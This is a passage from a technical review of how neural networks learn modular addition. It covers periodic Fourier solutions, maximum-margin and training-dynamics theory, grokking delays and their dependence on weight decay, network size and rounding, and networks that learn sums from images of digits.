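| Part of the square | After multiplying by the output weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(θc + φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½cos 2A | ¼cos(θ(2a − c) + φ₁ − φ₂) + ¼cos(θ(2a + c) + 3φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½cos 2B | ¼cos(θ(2b − c) − φ₁ + φ₂) + ¼cos(θ(2b + c) + φ₁ + 3φ₂) |
| cos(A + B) | **½cos(θ(a + b − c))** + ½cos(θ(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂) |
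| cos(A − B) | ½cos(θ(a − b − c) − 2φ₂) + ½cos(θ(a − b + c) + 2φ₁) |

Only the wave in bold has no phase left in it, because the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Across many neurons with the same frequency and random phases, the other eight waves average out to zero because each neuron shifts them by a different random amount. The bold wave is identical in every neuron, so it remains. Adding the remaining waves over all frequencies produces a spike at the right answer. For an odd modulus p, the (p − 1)/2 cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and to −½ at every other answer.

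With random phases, the unwanted terms cancel exactly only if there are infinitely many neurons, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's solution as an infinite-width one. A finite network with carefully chosen phases can also cancel them exactly. Morwani and colleagues use pairs of neurons that compute (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, and four such pairs per frequency give exactly cos(θ(a + b − c)).

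The networks Gromov trained found solutions close to the formula, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee. In most neurons, the output phase was close to the sum of the input phases, both with plain gradient descent and with a method that included weight decay. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the formula with random phases, because training can tune the cancellation. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers modulo 11.

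### Why waves beat a lookup table

Morwani and colleagues prove that waves give the largest possible margin. Because scaling up the weights widens the margin, they compare networks whose weights have the same overall size. They measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, each with 3p entries. The cube suits this network because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so the norm favors neither a few large neurons nor many small ones.

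The theorem assumes a prime modulus above 2, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a training set with all p² pairs. The network's margin is its smallest margin on any pair. At size 1, the largest possible value is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron's three weight lists are cosines of the same frequency, and their phases satisfy Gromov's condition. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

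The proof starts from the fact that the smallest margin can't exceed the average gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This average is a sum of contributions, one per neuron. Each neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one for each weight list. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls to 0.354 of its former value, so the two together give only 0.71 of what one frequency would have given. The best neurons therefore use one frequency each.

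To make the smallest margin as large as the average gap, the network also has to give all wrong answers the same score. A score curve that is high at the correct answer and level everywhere else contains every frequency in equal strength, so the network needs all of them. The lookup-table network produces the same curve but has a smaller margin. Even with its weights scaled as favourably as possible, its margin at modulus 71 works out at about a sixth of the maximum, and its disadvantage grows roughly with √p.

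An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019) connects the maximum margin to training. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the maximum. Gradient descent might never reach that network. Morwani and colleagues checked by training a network of 500 neurons at modulus 71. The margin approached the predicted value, nearly every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. When they used neurons that output zero for negative inputs and an ordinary weight penalty, the spread was just as even, but each neuron typically had only about 90% of its strength in one frequency.

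As the theorem predicts, neurons in trained transformers mostly respond to single frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on only five of its 56 frequencies instead of all of them. A lack of neurons can't be the reason, since it had 512 and the theorem requires only 448. The architecture probably matters more, because the theorem's network lacks the trained embedding and second hidden layer that reduced the number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' experiments.

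One possible explanation is that an extra layer changes how the output scales with the weight penalty. In a network with two layers of weights and neurons that cut off at zero, doubling all the weights multiplies both the output and the ordinary weight penalty by four. With a third layer, the output grows eightfold for the same fourfold penalty, which favours concentrating the weights in a few strong frequencies. This argument is heuristic, and the maximum-margin theorem doesn't cover this case.

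### How training picks the frequencies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse the training process. Their main network has 512 neurons and trains on the whole addition table modulo 23. Each neuron applies the same weights to both inputs, so φ₁ = φ₂, and Gromov's condition requires the output phase to be twice the input phase. The trained neurons satisfied this condition almost exactly.

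At the start, the weights are small and random, so every neuron is a mixture of all 11 frequencies. Each frequency has a strength in the input weights, a strength in the output weights and a misalignment D, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While the network's outputs are close to zero, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average gap from the maximum-margin proof. A frequency adds to that gap in proportion to

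(input strength)² × (output strength) × cos D.

Gradient descent raises this quantity by increasing the strengths at a rate proportional to cos D and turning the phases at a rate proportional to sin D until D reaches zero. At this stage, the neurons don't affect one another, and neither do the frequencies inside a neuron.

The frequencies still compete, because growth also depends on the strength already reached. With aligned phases and balanced strengths, a frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to its square. If one frequency starts at 1 and another at 1.1, the stronger one is at 110 by the time the weaker one reaches 10. This is what He and colleagues call a lottery ticket mechanism, and they prove that the frequency with the greatest initial strength and the smallest misalignment comes to dominate its neuron. Since each neuron starts from different random weights, different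 frequencies dominate different neurons, and with 512 neurons each of the 11 frequencies dominated at least one. The proof assumes small initial weights and describes the early part of training.

The neurons then combine by what He and colleagues call majority voting. Each neuron's score is a noisy version of cos(θ(a + b − c)), and most of the noise cancels when the phases are evenly spread, but some of it can't. With φ₁ equal to φ₂, the phases also drop out of the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c in the table above, and these waves produce false peaks half as high as the true one. For 7 + 5 at modulus 23, the right answer, 12, scores 10.5 in suitable units, 14 and 10 score 4.75, and all other answers score −1. The right answer has the highest score, so its probability approaches 1 as the weights grow. The pizza algorithm's weakness appears here too, because the three surviving waves at each frequency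 add up to cos²(θ(a − b)/2) · cos(θ(a + b − c)).

He and colleagues trained with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, but did most of the theory for squared ones, so they tested whether the difference matters. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square, the absolute value and the fourth power, but dropped to about 4%, which is chance, with the plain input or its cube. The ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value, and the plain input term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases. Squaring is therefore a fair substitute for the ReLU, at least in this network.

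### The same structure without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, got similar structure from a kernel machine. A kernel machine compares a new input with every training input using a fixed similarity formula, and finds the best weighting of the training examples by solving linear equations. On its own, it never changes how it represents its inputs. They added that ability by repeatedly fitting the machine, measuring which combinations of input entries its output responds to most strongly, and stretching the inputs along those combinations before the next fit.

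At modulus 61, the model fitted the training pairs perfectly in every round. For the first eight rounds, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero and the test loss didn't move, and then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Before that rise, the matrix that stretches the inputs had been changing gradually. The block linking the first number to the second developed stripes, with each row matching the row above shifted by one place, as in an addition table. Such a matrix is called circulant, and it decomposes naturally into Fourier waves. Two-layer neural networks trained on the same task developed the same stripes in their first-layer weights.

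The stripes alone are enough for a kernel machine to learn addition without the loop. Mallinar and colleagues showed this by filling a matrix with random numbers in the striped pattern and using it to transform the inputs. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data when given the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes with ordinary inputs. A random striped matrix contains all frequencies in haphazard proportions, so the striped pattern seems to matter more than any particular choice of frequencies.

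Their theorem supports the link to Fourier features, but it rests on strong assumptions. It shows that a kernel machine given all the pairs and a suitable circulant matrix for each answer computes the same function as the rotation algorithm with every frequency included. Each of those matrices already links each first number to the second number a fixed number of steps away. The theorem therefore proves that circulant features are sufficient, but the evidence that the loop finds them from part of the table is experimental.

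Periodic structure therefore shouldn't be credited to neurons or to gradient descent on weights. The task and the one-hot inputs look the same after shifting every number by one, and a learner that can adapt its features seems to learn this symmetry. The kernel result isn't fully independent evidence, though, because its stretching step comes from a hypothesis about how neural networks learn features. The two methods may agree partly because the kernel method imitates neural networks.

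### Counting the weights that matter

Singular learning theory measures how many weight settings near the trained one work almost as well. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply it to the squared network in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near the solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ when ε is small.

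With two weights and a bowl-shaped loss, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss depends on only one weight, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In general, an ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and every direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss lowers λ. Twice λ is therefore a count of the weights that affect the loss locally.

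In the theory's Bayesian account of learning, if two regions fit n examples equally well and n is large, the region whose λ is lower by 1 gets roughly n times as much probability. Cullen and colleagues propose that memorising solutions have a higher λ than solutions that follow the rule, which would make the rule-following solutions more probable.

Their measurements fit this. At modulus 53, with 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. Average curvature, a more familiar measure of how sharply the loss rises, also rose and then fell, but it started to increase again after the network had mastered the task, while λ was still falling.

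The evidence that λ falls when the network learns the rule comes from measurements, not from the formulas. For a network that memorises by adjusting only its output weights, Cullen and colleagues derive a λ of at most pK/2, where K is the number of hidden neurons. For a typical solution that uses all its weights, they derive K(3p − 1)/2, because each neuron has 3p weights and one direction is free (scaling the input weights up and the output weights down to match). At modulus 53 with 1,024 neurons, these come to about 27,000 and 81,000. The two values aren't comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so the higher second value doesn't show that λ rises when the network learns the rule. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained solution may have a lower λ than their typical one.

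The theory also describes ideal Bayesian learning, and no complete proof yet connects this to the path gradient descent follows. In addition, λ is a single number that doesn't indicate whether the weights that matter form waves, so it complements the other theorems without confirming them.

### Prime moduli and modulus 10

All these results use one-hot inputs, but their other assumptions vary:

| Result | Modulus | Neuron or kernel | Pairs required |
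|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov, closed-form weights | any | squared | none |
| Morwani and colleagues, maximum margin | prime | squared | all |
| He and colleagues, training dynamics | prime | mainly squared | all |
| Mallinar and colleagues, kernel theorem | prime | squared | all |

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), another theory of the task, also assumes a prime modulus, neurons with squared activations and one-hot input pairs. The maximum-margin theorem's requirement that training include all the pairs is a significant restriction, because a network trained on the whole table has no unseen pairs. The theorem therefore explains the form of the solution but not why a network that has seen 30% of the table gets the rest right.

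The derivations above would mostly work with any odd modulus, prime or not, so modulus 10 is a problem mainly because it is even. Gromov's formula still works for modulus 10. With frequencies 1 to 5 in equal strength, the scores for 7 + 5 are proportional to 5 for the answer 2, 0 for the other even digits and −1 for the odd digits.

The maximum-margin proof fails for modulus 10 because of frequency 5. Any other frequency k is paired with 10 − k, and a neuron's strength is split between the two. Frequency 5 is paired with itself, so a neuron that uses it contributes √2 times as much to the average gap as a neuron at any other frequency. The proof would then lead to a network of only frequency-5 neurons, which can't do the task. The best network at modulus 10 may still be periodic, but proving this would require a different argument.

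The voting scheme of He and colleagues fails on ten of the hundred digit pairs, those whose digits differ by 5. For these pairs, the factor cos²(θ(a − b)/2) is zero at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The remaining frequencies, 2 and 4, give equal scores to answers that differ by 5, so for 7 + 2 the scheme scores 9 and 4 equally. A network of this design that gets all hundred pairs right must therefore have some neurons that mix frequencies or use separate weights for the two inputs.

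### How far the theorems reach

The method behind the maximum-margin theorem also works for other tasks with a strong symmetry. Morwani and colleagues apply it to parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of minus signs among k chosen inputs is odd or even, and prove that the best network gives all k inputs equal weight and ignores the rest. They also apply it to the reorderings of up to five objects, where group representations replace waves. They fit the network to each task, so for parity of k inputs the neurons raise their input to the power k. That is reasonable in a proof, but someone training a network on an unfamiliar task wouldn't know which power to choose.

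All of these arguments average over a complete and perfectly symmetric set of inputs. Photographs, sentences and handwritten digits don't provide one. With digits, for example, no exact operation turns every picture of a 7 into a picture of an 8. For such data, the theorems suggest the hypothesis that networks learn features matching the data's regularities, but this has to be tested case by case.

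Even within arithmetic, a small change in the rule can stop a network from solving the task. Gromov's formula extends to any rule that adds a function of a to a function of b, such as a² + b². For (a + b)², the formula gets only about half the answers right, because most squares have two square roots. Networks failed to generalise on a³ + ab² + b even when trained on more than 90% of the table. With modulus 10 there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible tables, nearly all of them without any pattern. Gromov wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to predict which rules a given architecture will learn.

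## When the structure appears during training

The theorems describe the solution that training should reach, but most don't specify when training will reach it. Power and colleagues made the timing a research question in 2022, when they first described grokking. They also found that networks take longer to generalize when the training set is smaller. Other groups soon proposed explanations, and several studies from 2026 test them by training many networks under controlled conditions.

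### Explanations for the delay

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) attributed the delay to good embeddings forming slowly, while a network can quickly fit answers to whatever embeddings it has. In a toy model of addition, they calculated how long good embeddings take to form. They sorted training runs into four phases. In comprehension, training and test accuracy rise together, and in grokking, test accuracy rises much later than training accuracy. In memorisation, only training accuracy rises, and in confusion, neither does. The size of the training set helps determine which phase a run falls into.

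*Omnigrok* (2022), by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, explains the delay by the overall size of the weights. Networks can easily fit their training examples with large weights, but they do well on new examples only if their weights are in a narrower range. A network whose initial weights are too large therefore fits the training set at once but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them. The group also tested this outside arithmetic by training a network to classify MNIST digits. They multiplied its initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, and test accuracy again rose late.

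Varma and colleagues (2023) describe a competition between two circuits, parts of a network that each do one job. The memorising circuit forms quickly but needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas the rule-following circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the rule-following circuit once the training set passes a critical size. They measured how large the weights must be for memorising by training networks on random labels, where there is no rule to find.

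Generalisation must depend on more than whether the training set reaches a critical number of examples. It seems to depend on how much of the rule the training pairs reveal. When Tian and colleagues kept each pair on the same side of the split as its reverse, generalisation failed even though the training set was the same size. Generalisation gradually returned as they lowered the share of reversed pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

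Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) see the delay as a switch from "lazy" to "rich" training. Lazy training leaves a network's internal features almost unchanged and adjusts only how the network combines them, whereas rich training changes the features themselves. The researchers developed the idea on a regression task with a two-layer network, where scaling the network's output controls how fast the features can change.

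Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that rounding in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, stopped networks from ever generalising when they were trained without weight decay or similar regularisation. As the right answer's logit grows relative to the others, its probability approaches 1. With ten possible answers and 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of 20 over every other logit is enough for the probability to round to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0, and training can then stall. Replacing the softmax with a numerically stable alternative fixed the problem.

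These accounts overlap. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaling up a network's output is mathematically equivalent to starting with large weights, so the experiments behind *Omnigrok* and the lazy-to-rich account are closely related. The accounts differ more clearly on whether anything useful happens inside the network while its test accuracy is still flat.

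### Before the jump

A strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account implies that features do not change until test accuracy starts to rise. To test this, Chou and colleagues treated the last layer of each network as the readout and everything before it as the encoder. They projected the encoder's codes onto progressively fewer random directions and recorded the smallest number that kept the answers separable by flat boundaries at least half the time. A smaller number of directions indicates better-organised codes.

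They applied this measure to addition modulo 113, to combining reorderings of five objects, and to parity. In every combination of task and architecture, part of the improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. Averaged over three seeds, this share ranged from roughly 20% to 80% on training inputs and roughly 5% to 50% on test inputs. Features therefore improve early, although a share of 5% is close to what the strict reading implies.

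In the MNIST network from *Omnigrok*, by contrast, the internal representations got worse while test accuracy was flat. A probe trained on them lost accuracy, and they needed more directions to stay separable. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. This is consistent with *Omnigrok*, which also attributes the delay to the large initial weights, but it makes the MNIST result weak evidence that image classifiers grok under normal training. A late rise in test accuracy can come from slowly improving features or from the network recovering from poor initial weights.

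There is quite direct evidence that networks trained on modular addition develop structure before they generalize. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using 15 seeds. Swaroop saved each network when it first got 99% of its training pairs right, at which point the networks got almost none of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop then extracted each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, discarded the rest, and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves. The rebuilt networks got 85% of the unseen pairs right, compared with about 1%, which is chance, when the same procedure was applied to random weights.

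The saved networks did worse than chance on pairs missing from the table, probably because they predicted the answer from one number in the pair. This method helps with the pairs in an incomplete table but favors wrong answers for the missing ones.

The 85% came from using square waves, which jump between two values, for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. Using cosines for both gave 81%. The trained networks' input weights were also nearly square waves, unlike the smooth waves in Gromov's formula. Swaroop found this only with ReLU neurons.

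In another set of runs, Swaroop gave 30% of the training pairs wrong answers. Even at the end of training, these networks got only 0.4% of the unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions got 95.8%.

Like a successful probe, these results show that the frequencies and phases are present in the weights, but not that the network already computes with them. The rebuilding also corrects uneven strengths by giving every neuron the same one. When Swaroop kept the strengths and offsets that the networks had learned by the time they fitted their training pairs, the rebuilt versions got only 37% to 63% right. Part of the remaining training apparently goes into evening out the neurons. This fits the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues saw and the analysis by He and colleagues, in which phases line up early.

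The method can also miss structure. With neurons that use the tanh function, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs, fully trained networks were 99.6% accurate, but their rebuilt versions scored about 1%. Early structure also does not guarantee that a network will generalise later. Some frequencies stood out even in Tian and colleagues' runs that never generalised, though much more weakly.

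### Weight decay, depth and architecture

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a fifth of the table for modulus 97 and varied one design choice after another, with three to five seeds per setting. They measured the delay as the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 99% on the test pairs. Weight decay had the largest effect. For a four-layer network without attention, the results were:

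| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | could not fit the training pairs |

Doubling the best weight decay stopped the network from learning anything. A transformer trained with a different optimiser generalised in every run with weight decay from 0.1 to 5.0, the highest value tested. Suitable weight decay values can therefore differ greatly between networks.

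This makes it hard to compare designs fairly. The paper's abstract reports that the transformer took 1.11 times as long as the network without attention, but the text replaces this with 1.90, measured at what looked like the best weight decay for each. The 1.90 is also uncertain. With three seeds at those settings, the transformer was slightly faster, with a mean delay of 24,000 steps against 25,333. With five seeds, its mean delay was 50,800 steps against 26,800, and its runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 38,745) that more seeds could change the ranking again.

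The effect of depth also depends on the setting. None of the five four-layer networks in the depth experiment generalised, and the abstract presents this as a failure of that depth. All five generalised in a wider version with a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Manir and Rupa attribute the earlier failures to weight decay so strong that the networks couldn't fit even their training pairs. With that stronger weight decay, two of five ReLU networks generalised, but none of the networks using GELU, a smoother alternative, did. In the wider version, both kinds generalised in all five runs, and the GELU networks did so about four times faster.

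One of their measurements supports the weight-size account. Five networks of equal width generalised when their weights had shrunk to a similar average size, about 0.022, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. But each configuration had only one run, and the weights had nearly stopped shrinking by then, so the similar sizes might only reflect where the weights settle.

Manir and Rupa repeated the comparisons of architecture and neuron type on multiplication modulo 97 and got the same rankings. This check is not fully independent, because they left out zero, and multiplying the remaining 96 numbers modulo 97 is the same as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

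### How large the network is

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a network with room to memorise does not always do so, although the delay reported by Power and colleagues might suggest it would. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo a prime, with ten seeds for each size and prime.

Networks trained on random labels could memorise about 0.785 bits per weight. For modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs, and storing their answers takes about 43,000 bits, so a network with roughly 55,000 weights should have room for all of them. Yet somewhat larger networks still generalised without delay.

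The delay set in near the network size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule. Song and Ye timed memorising on random labels and rule learning on division. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more, so the two times crossed at some size. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, this crossing size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every seed showed a delay. The delay typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing, and this offset changed with the training settings.

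They also fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated them to larger primes, where the training sets are larger. The formulas predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would show a delay in all ten seeds. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The estimate of 168 had an interval from 149 to 193, so the exceptions don't refute the general trend. The long delay that made these tasks famous seems to occur in networks that are large relative to the amount of training data.

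### Addition modulo 10 over hundreds of runs

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied the last-digit task itself over far more runs. It is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, with public code and records of each run. The network is a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights and 16 numbers per embedding. It had previously been trained on a small amount of web text but could not write coherent sentences. It reads sums as text, such as "7+5=", and has to produce the last digit of the answer.

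A run counts as a success if its best accuracy on unseen inputs reaches 70%. Ootani calls this grokking, but in the setting that worked best, accuracy on training and unseen pairs stayed near chance for 320 to 760 passes through the data and then rose almost together, with training accuracy never far ahead. This is closer to the immediate generalisation in Song and Ye's small networks than to the long delay that Power and colleagues reported.

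The 70% threshold is also rather lenient for addition. Ootani trained on 80 of the 100 pairs, leaving 20 for testing. With a random split, a network that had memorised its training pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter (5 + 7 equals 7 + 5) would get about 73% of the test pairs right. Some of the networks counted as successes may therefore not have learned the rule for addition.

Weight decay again helped only within a limited range. The success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Raising the threshold for success to 80% accuracy lowered the rates at 0.01 and 0.1 to 17% and 70% but left the pattern intact.

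To find out how much training data is needed, Ootani used harder rules with four input digits and 10,000 possible inputs, and varied the coverage. The numbers of successful runs were:

| Rule | 10% coverage | 20% coverage | 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd, modulo 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, modulo 9 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd, modulo 10 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
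| (a + b)(c + d), modulo 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For modulus 7, the success rate rose from zero at 5% coverage to three out of three runs at 10%. With ten seeds at 20% coverage, every run succeeded for both rules at modulus 8, but only four and three runs, respectively, succeeded at modulus 10. By 30%, nearly every run at modulus 10 succeeded. Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on the number of possible answers and much less on the rule.

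The effect of the modulus may also come from the inputs, which were always the digits 0 to 9. With modulus 7, the digits 0 and 7 have the same effect, as do 1 and 8, and 2 and 9, so the 10,000 inputs amount to only 7⁴ = 2,401 different cases, and the same coverage reveals more of the rule. Ootani found that the pattern also appears with three inputs, but that experiment used the same ten digits. It also had an odd exception at 30% coverage, where none of the ten runs with modulus 5 succeeded but all ten with modulus 6 did.

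Splitting a rule into steps reduced the number of examples needed to cover its inputs. With 160 examples of ab + cd modulo 10, a single network failed in all ten runs. Two networks, one trained on 80 products and the other on 80 sums, together passed the threshold in all ten runs at weight decay 0.1. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the four-digit inputs, while 80 examples cover 80% of a two-digit table. A single network trained to write out the intermediate products still failed, so the extra supervision wasn't the reason the two networks succeeded. In several of the successful runs, the adding network had mostly memorised its table. One got 97% of the sums right on its training pairs and 10% on the others.

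### Rounding errors that change the outcome

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000004 to 1 twice leaves 1, but adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 1.00000012. Changing the number of processor threads that share a calculation changes only this order.

Ootani trained 300 seeds on the last-digit task with one thread and again with four, keeping the split, the order of the examples and the initial weights the same. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, of which 28 succeeded only with four threads and 21 only with one. One seed dropped from 80% accuracy on unseen pairs to zero. The total number of successful seeds changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four.

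At weight decay 0.1, switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. The success totals were again almost equal, at 86 on the ordinary processor and 85 on the graphics processor. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the ordinary processor, nine succeeded on the graphics processor. If the seed had no influence, one would expect about 25 changed outcomes, so at this setting a seed's result on one device was a weak predictor of its result on the other. The seed mattered more in the thread experiment, where one would expect about 115 changes by the same reasoning.

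With only 20 test pairs, a single pair may account for some of these changes. As the threshold varied between 60% and 80%, the count ranged from 45 to 62 for threads and from 8 to 23 for devices. Rounding clearly affects which runs succeed, but the exact rates depend on the threshold. Ootani doesn't claim that large networks are equally sensitive, and averaging over many more weights might make them less so.

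Ootani also reports three conclusions that later runs overturned. The network seemed unable to learn ab + cd modulo 10, the thread count seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and the graphics processor seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%. The last two effects vanished when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions. The paper describes all three conclusions as coming from single runs, but success rates require several runs, and the network failed to learn the rule with all ten seeds tested at about 8% coverage. Increasing coverage to 40%, rather than running more seeds, revealed the mistake, because the same network then learned the rule almost perfectly.

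### Digits without a visible circle

Ootani found no clean circle in the digit embeddings. Among 42 networks trained on addition modulo 10, accuracy on unseen pairs was almost unrelated to how strongly the embeddings favoured a single frequency. Outputs were more periodic in the five networks that generalised than in the 37 that memorised, but a network that gets the sums right has periodic outputs almost by definition. The networks used the same embeddings to read digits and to produce answers, and those embeddings had already been trained on text. Ootani tested only this design, so the missing circle may be specific to it.

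*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) found that whether the order of the digits is visible depends on what else a network learns. The researchers trained small transformers on ListOps, a set of nested expressions such as the maximum of 3 and the minimum of 7, 4 and 9, and had them write out the intermediate steps. Some networks saw only sums modulo 10, while others also saw maximum and median.

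Both and colleagues took the networks that reached 95% accuracy, computed how similar the embeddings of each pair of digits were, averaged these similarities over the networks, and plotted the directions in which the digits differed most. The plots showed no discernible pattern for networks trained only on sums, but for networks that had also learned maximum and median, the digits appeared in order, with odd separated from even. The researchers caution that ten digits are too few for firm conclusions about some of these patterns, but they found similar results at modulus 26. The additional tasks also made addition easier to learn, and at modulus 10, networks less than half as large could learn it.

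The structure seems to help cause this improvement. With a larger modulus, they trained a network on sums and products together and then gradually moved it to sums alone. That network got more than 95% of the sums right, while a network trained on sums from the start stayed at about 15%. They also shuffled the answers in the addition table, keeping only the rule that a + b equals b + a. Adding maximum and median to the training then made the table harder to learn, presumably because the order of the numbers no longer helped predict the answers.

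The absence of a pattern after training on sums alone is harder to interpret, partly because the results were averaged over many networks. If each network placed the digits on a circle but used its own frequency, averaging could hide the circles. The test also held back triples of digits rather than pairs, so a network could do well by memorising a table of pairs. At modulus 10, the shuffled table needed a slightly smaller network than real addition did, so the sum-only networks may have memorised the pairs and formed no circle because they didn't need the addition rule.

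### What one run can show

Some findings recur across these set-ups. Networks need to train on enough of the table to learn the rule, and too much weight decay stops them from learning. Too little usually delays or prevents generalisation, although Gromov's networks and a fifth of Ootani's learned the rule without any. The early improvement inside the network also appears both in transformers and in networks without attention, measured in several ways. But the required coverage, the best weight decay, the length of the delay, the effect of depth and the presence of a visible circle all vary with the design, so studying one configuration can't establish any of them in general.

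A single successful run proves that a network can learn the task in that setting, but a single failure is only weak evidence that it can't. Ootani measured a 27% success rate at weight decay 0.01, and at that rate ten runs in a row would all fail about 4% of the time. If five runs all fail, as with Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. After three failures, it could be as high as 63%.

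Claims about how one particular network works, such as Nanda and colleagues' account of theirs, don't depend on what other seeds would have done. But claims that training generally produces such networks, or that a design change affects the outcome, require success rates over many seeds, the same seeds under both conditions, and more than one value of weight decay and coverage.

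## Learning sums from pictures of digits

In the symbol version, every 7 is the same token, but in the image version every handwritten 7 is a different grid of pixels, so the network has to learn to recognise digits as well as add them. Its only feedback is the correct sum. If it answers 13 to pictures of a 7 and a 5, it may have misread the 5 as a 6 or added wrongly, and the correct sum, 12, doesn't show which mistake it made.

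### Reading and adding at once

Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, used pictures for the answers too. Their network took in two pictures of seven-digit numbers, printed in a standard font, and output a picture of the sum. It had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 150,000 examples. Hoshen and Peleg ran character-recognition software on the output pictures and found that 1.9% of the digits were wrong on new examples. If the errors in the seven digits were independent, about 87% of the answers would be entirely right.

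There are 25 trillion possible pairs of these numbers, so almost every test question was new. But in each of the last six columns, each of the 100 digit pairs appeared about 1,500 times during training. The network could therefore have memorised the last digit of each pair's sum for every column, and needed to generalise only to handle the carries.

The neurons in the first hidden layer each responded to a particular digit at a particular position. To test the arithmetic without the reading, Hoshen and Peleg replaced the pictures with lists that marked which digit stood where, and removed the first and last hidden layers. The shares of wrong digits were:

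| Task | Pictures | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Subtraction | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Multiplication | 71.5% | 37.6% |
| Addition in Roman numerals | 74.3% | 0.7% |

Multiplication was hard for the network even when it didn't have to read the numbers from pictures. With Roman numerals, it learned the arithmetic almost perfectly from lists but failed completely from pictures. Hoshen and Peleg attributed this to the difficulty of learning to read the numerals and do the arithmetic at the same time. They suggested teaching the network to recognise the characters first but didn't try it. The pictures were also much larger, because the numerals were up to 35 characters long.

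### New handwriting and new pairs

A test set can contain new handwriting, new pairs of digits or both. Splitting the images at random, the usual practice in machine learning, tests only new handwriting. A network could pass that test by learning to recognise each of the 100 pairs as a separate kind of picture and memorising its answer. A test on new pairs is needed to show whether the network can combine digits it has seen only in other pairs.

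Bloice and colleagues made 1,000 images for each of the 100 digit pairs and held out ten pairs from training. They repeated the experiment with ten different splits. The network gave its answer as a decimal number. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the answer was right 70.9% of the time on average, though accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% across splits. The mean squared error on the unseen pairs was 0.85, far below 8.25, the lowest a network could reach by reading only one digit, so the network used both.

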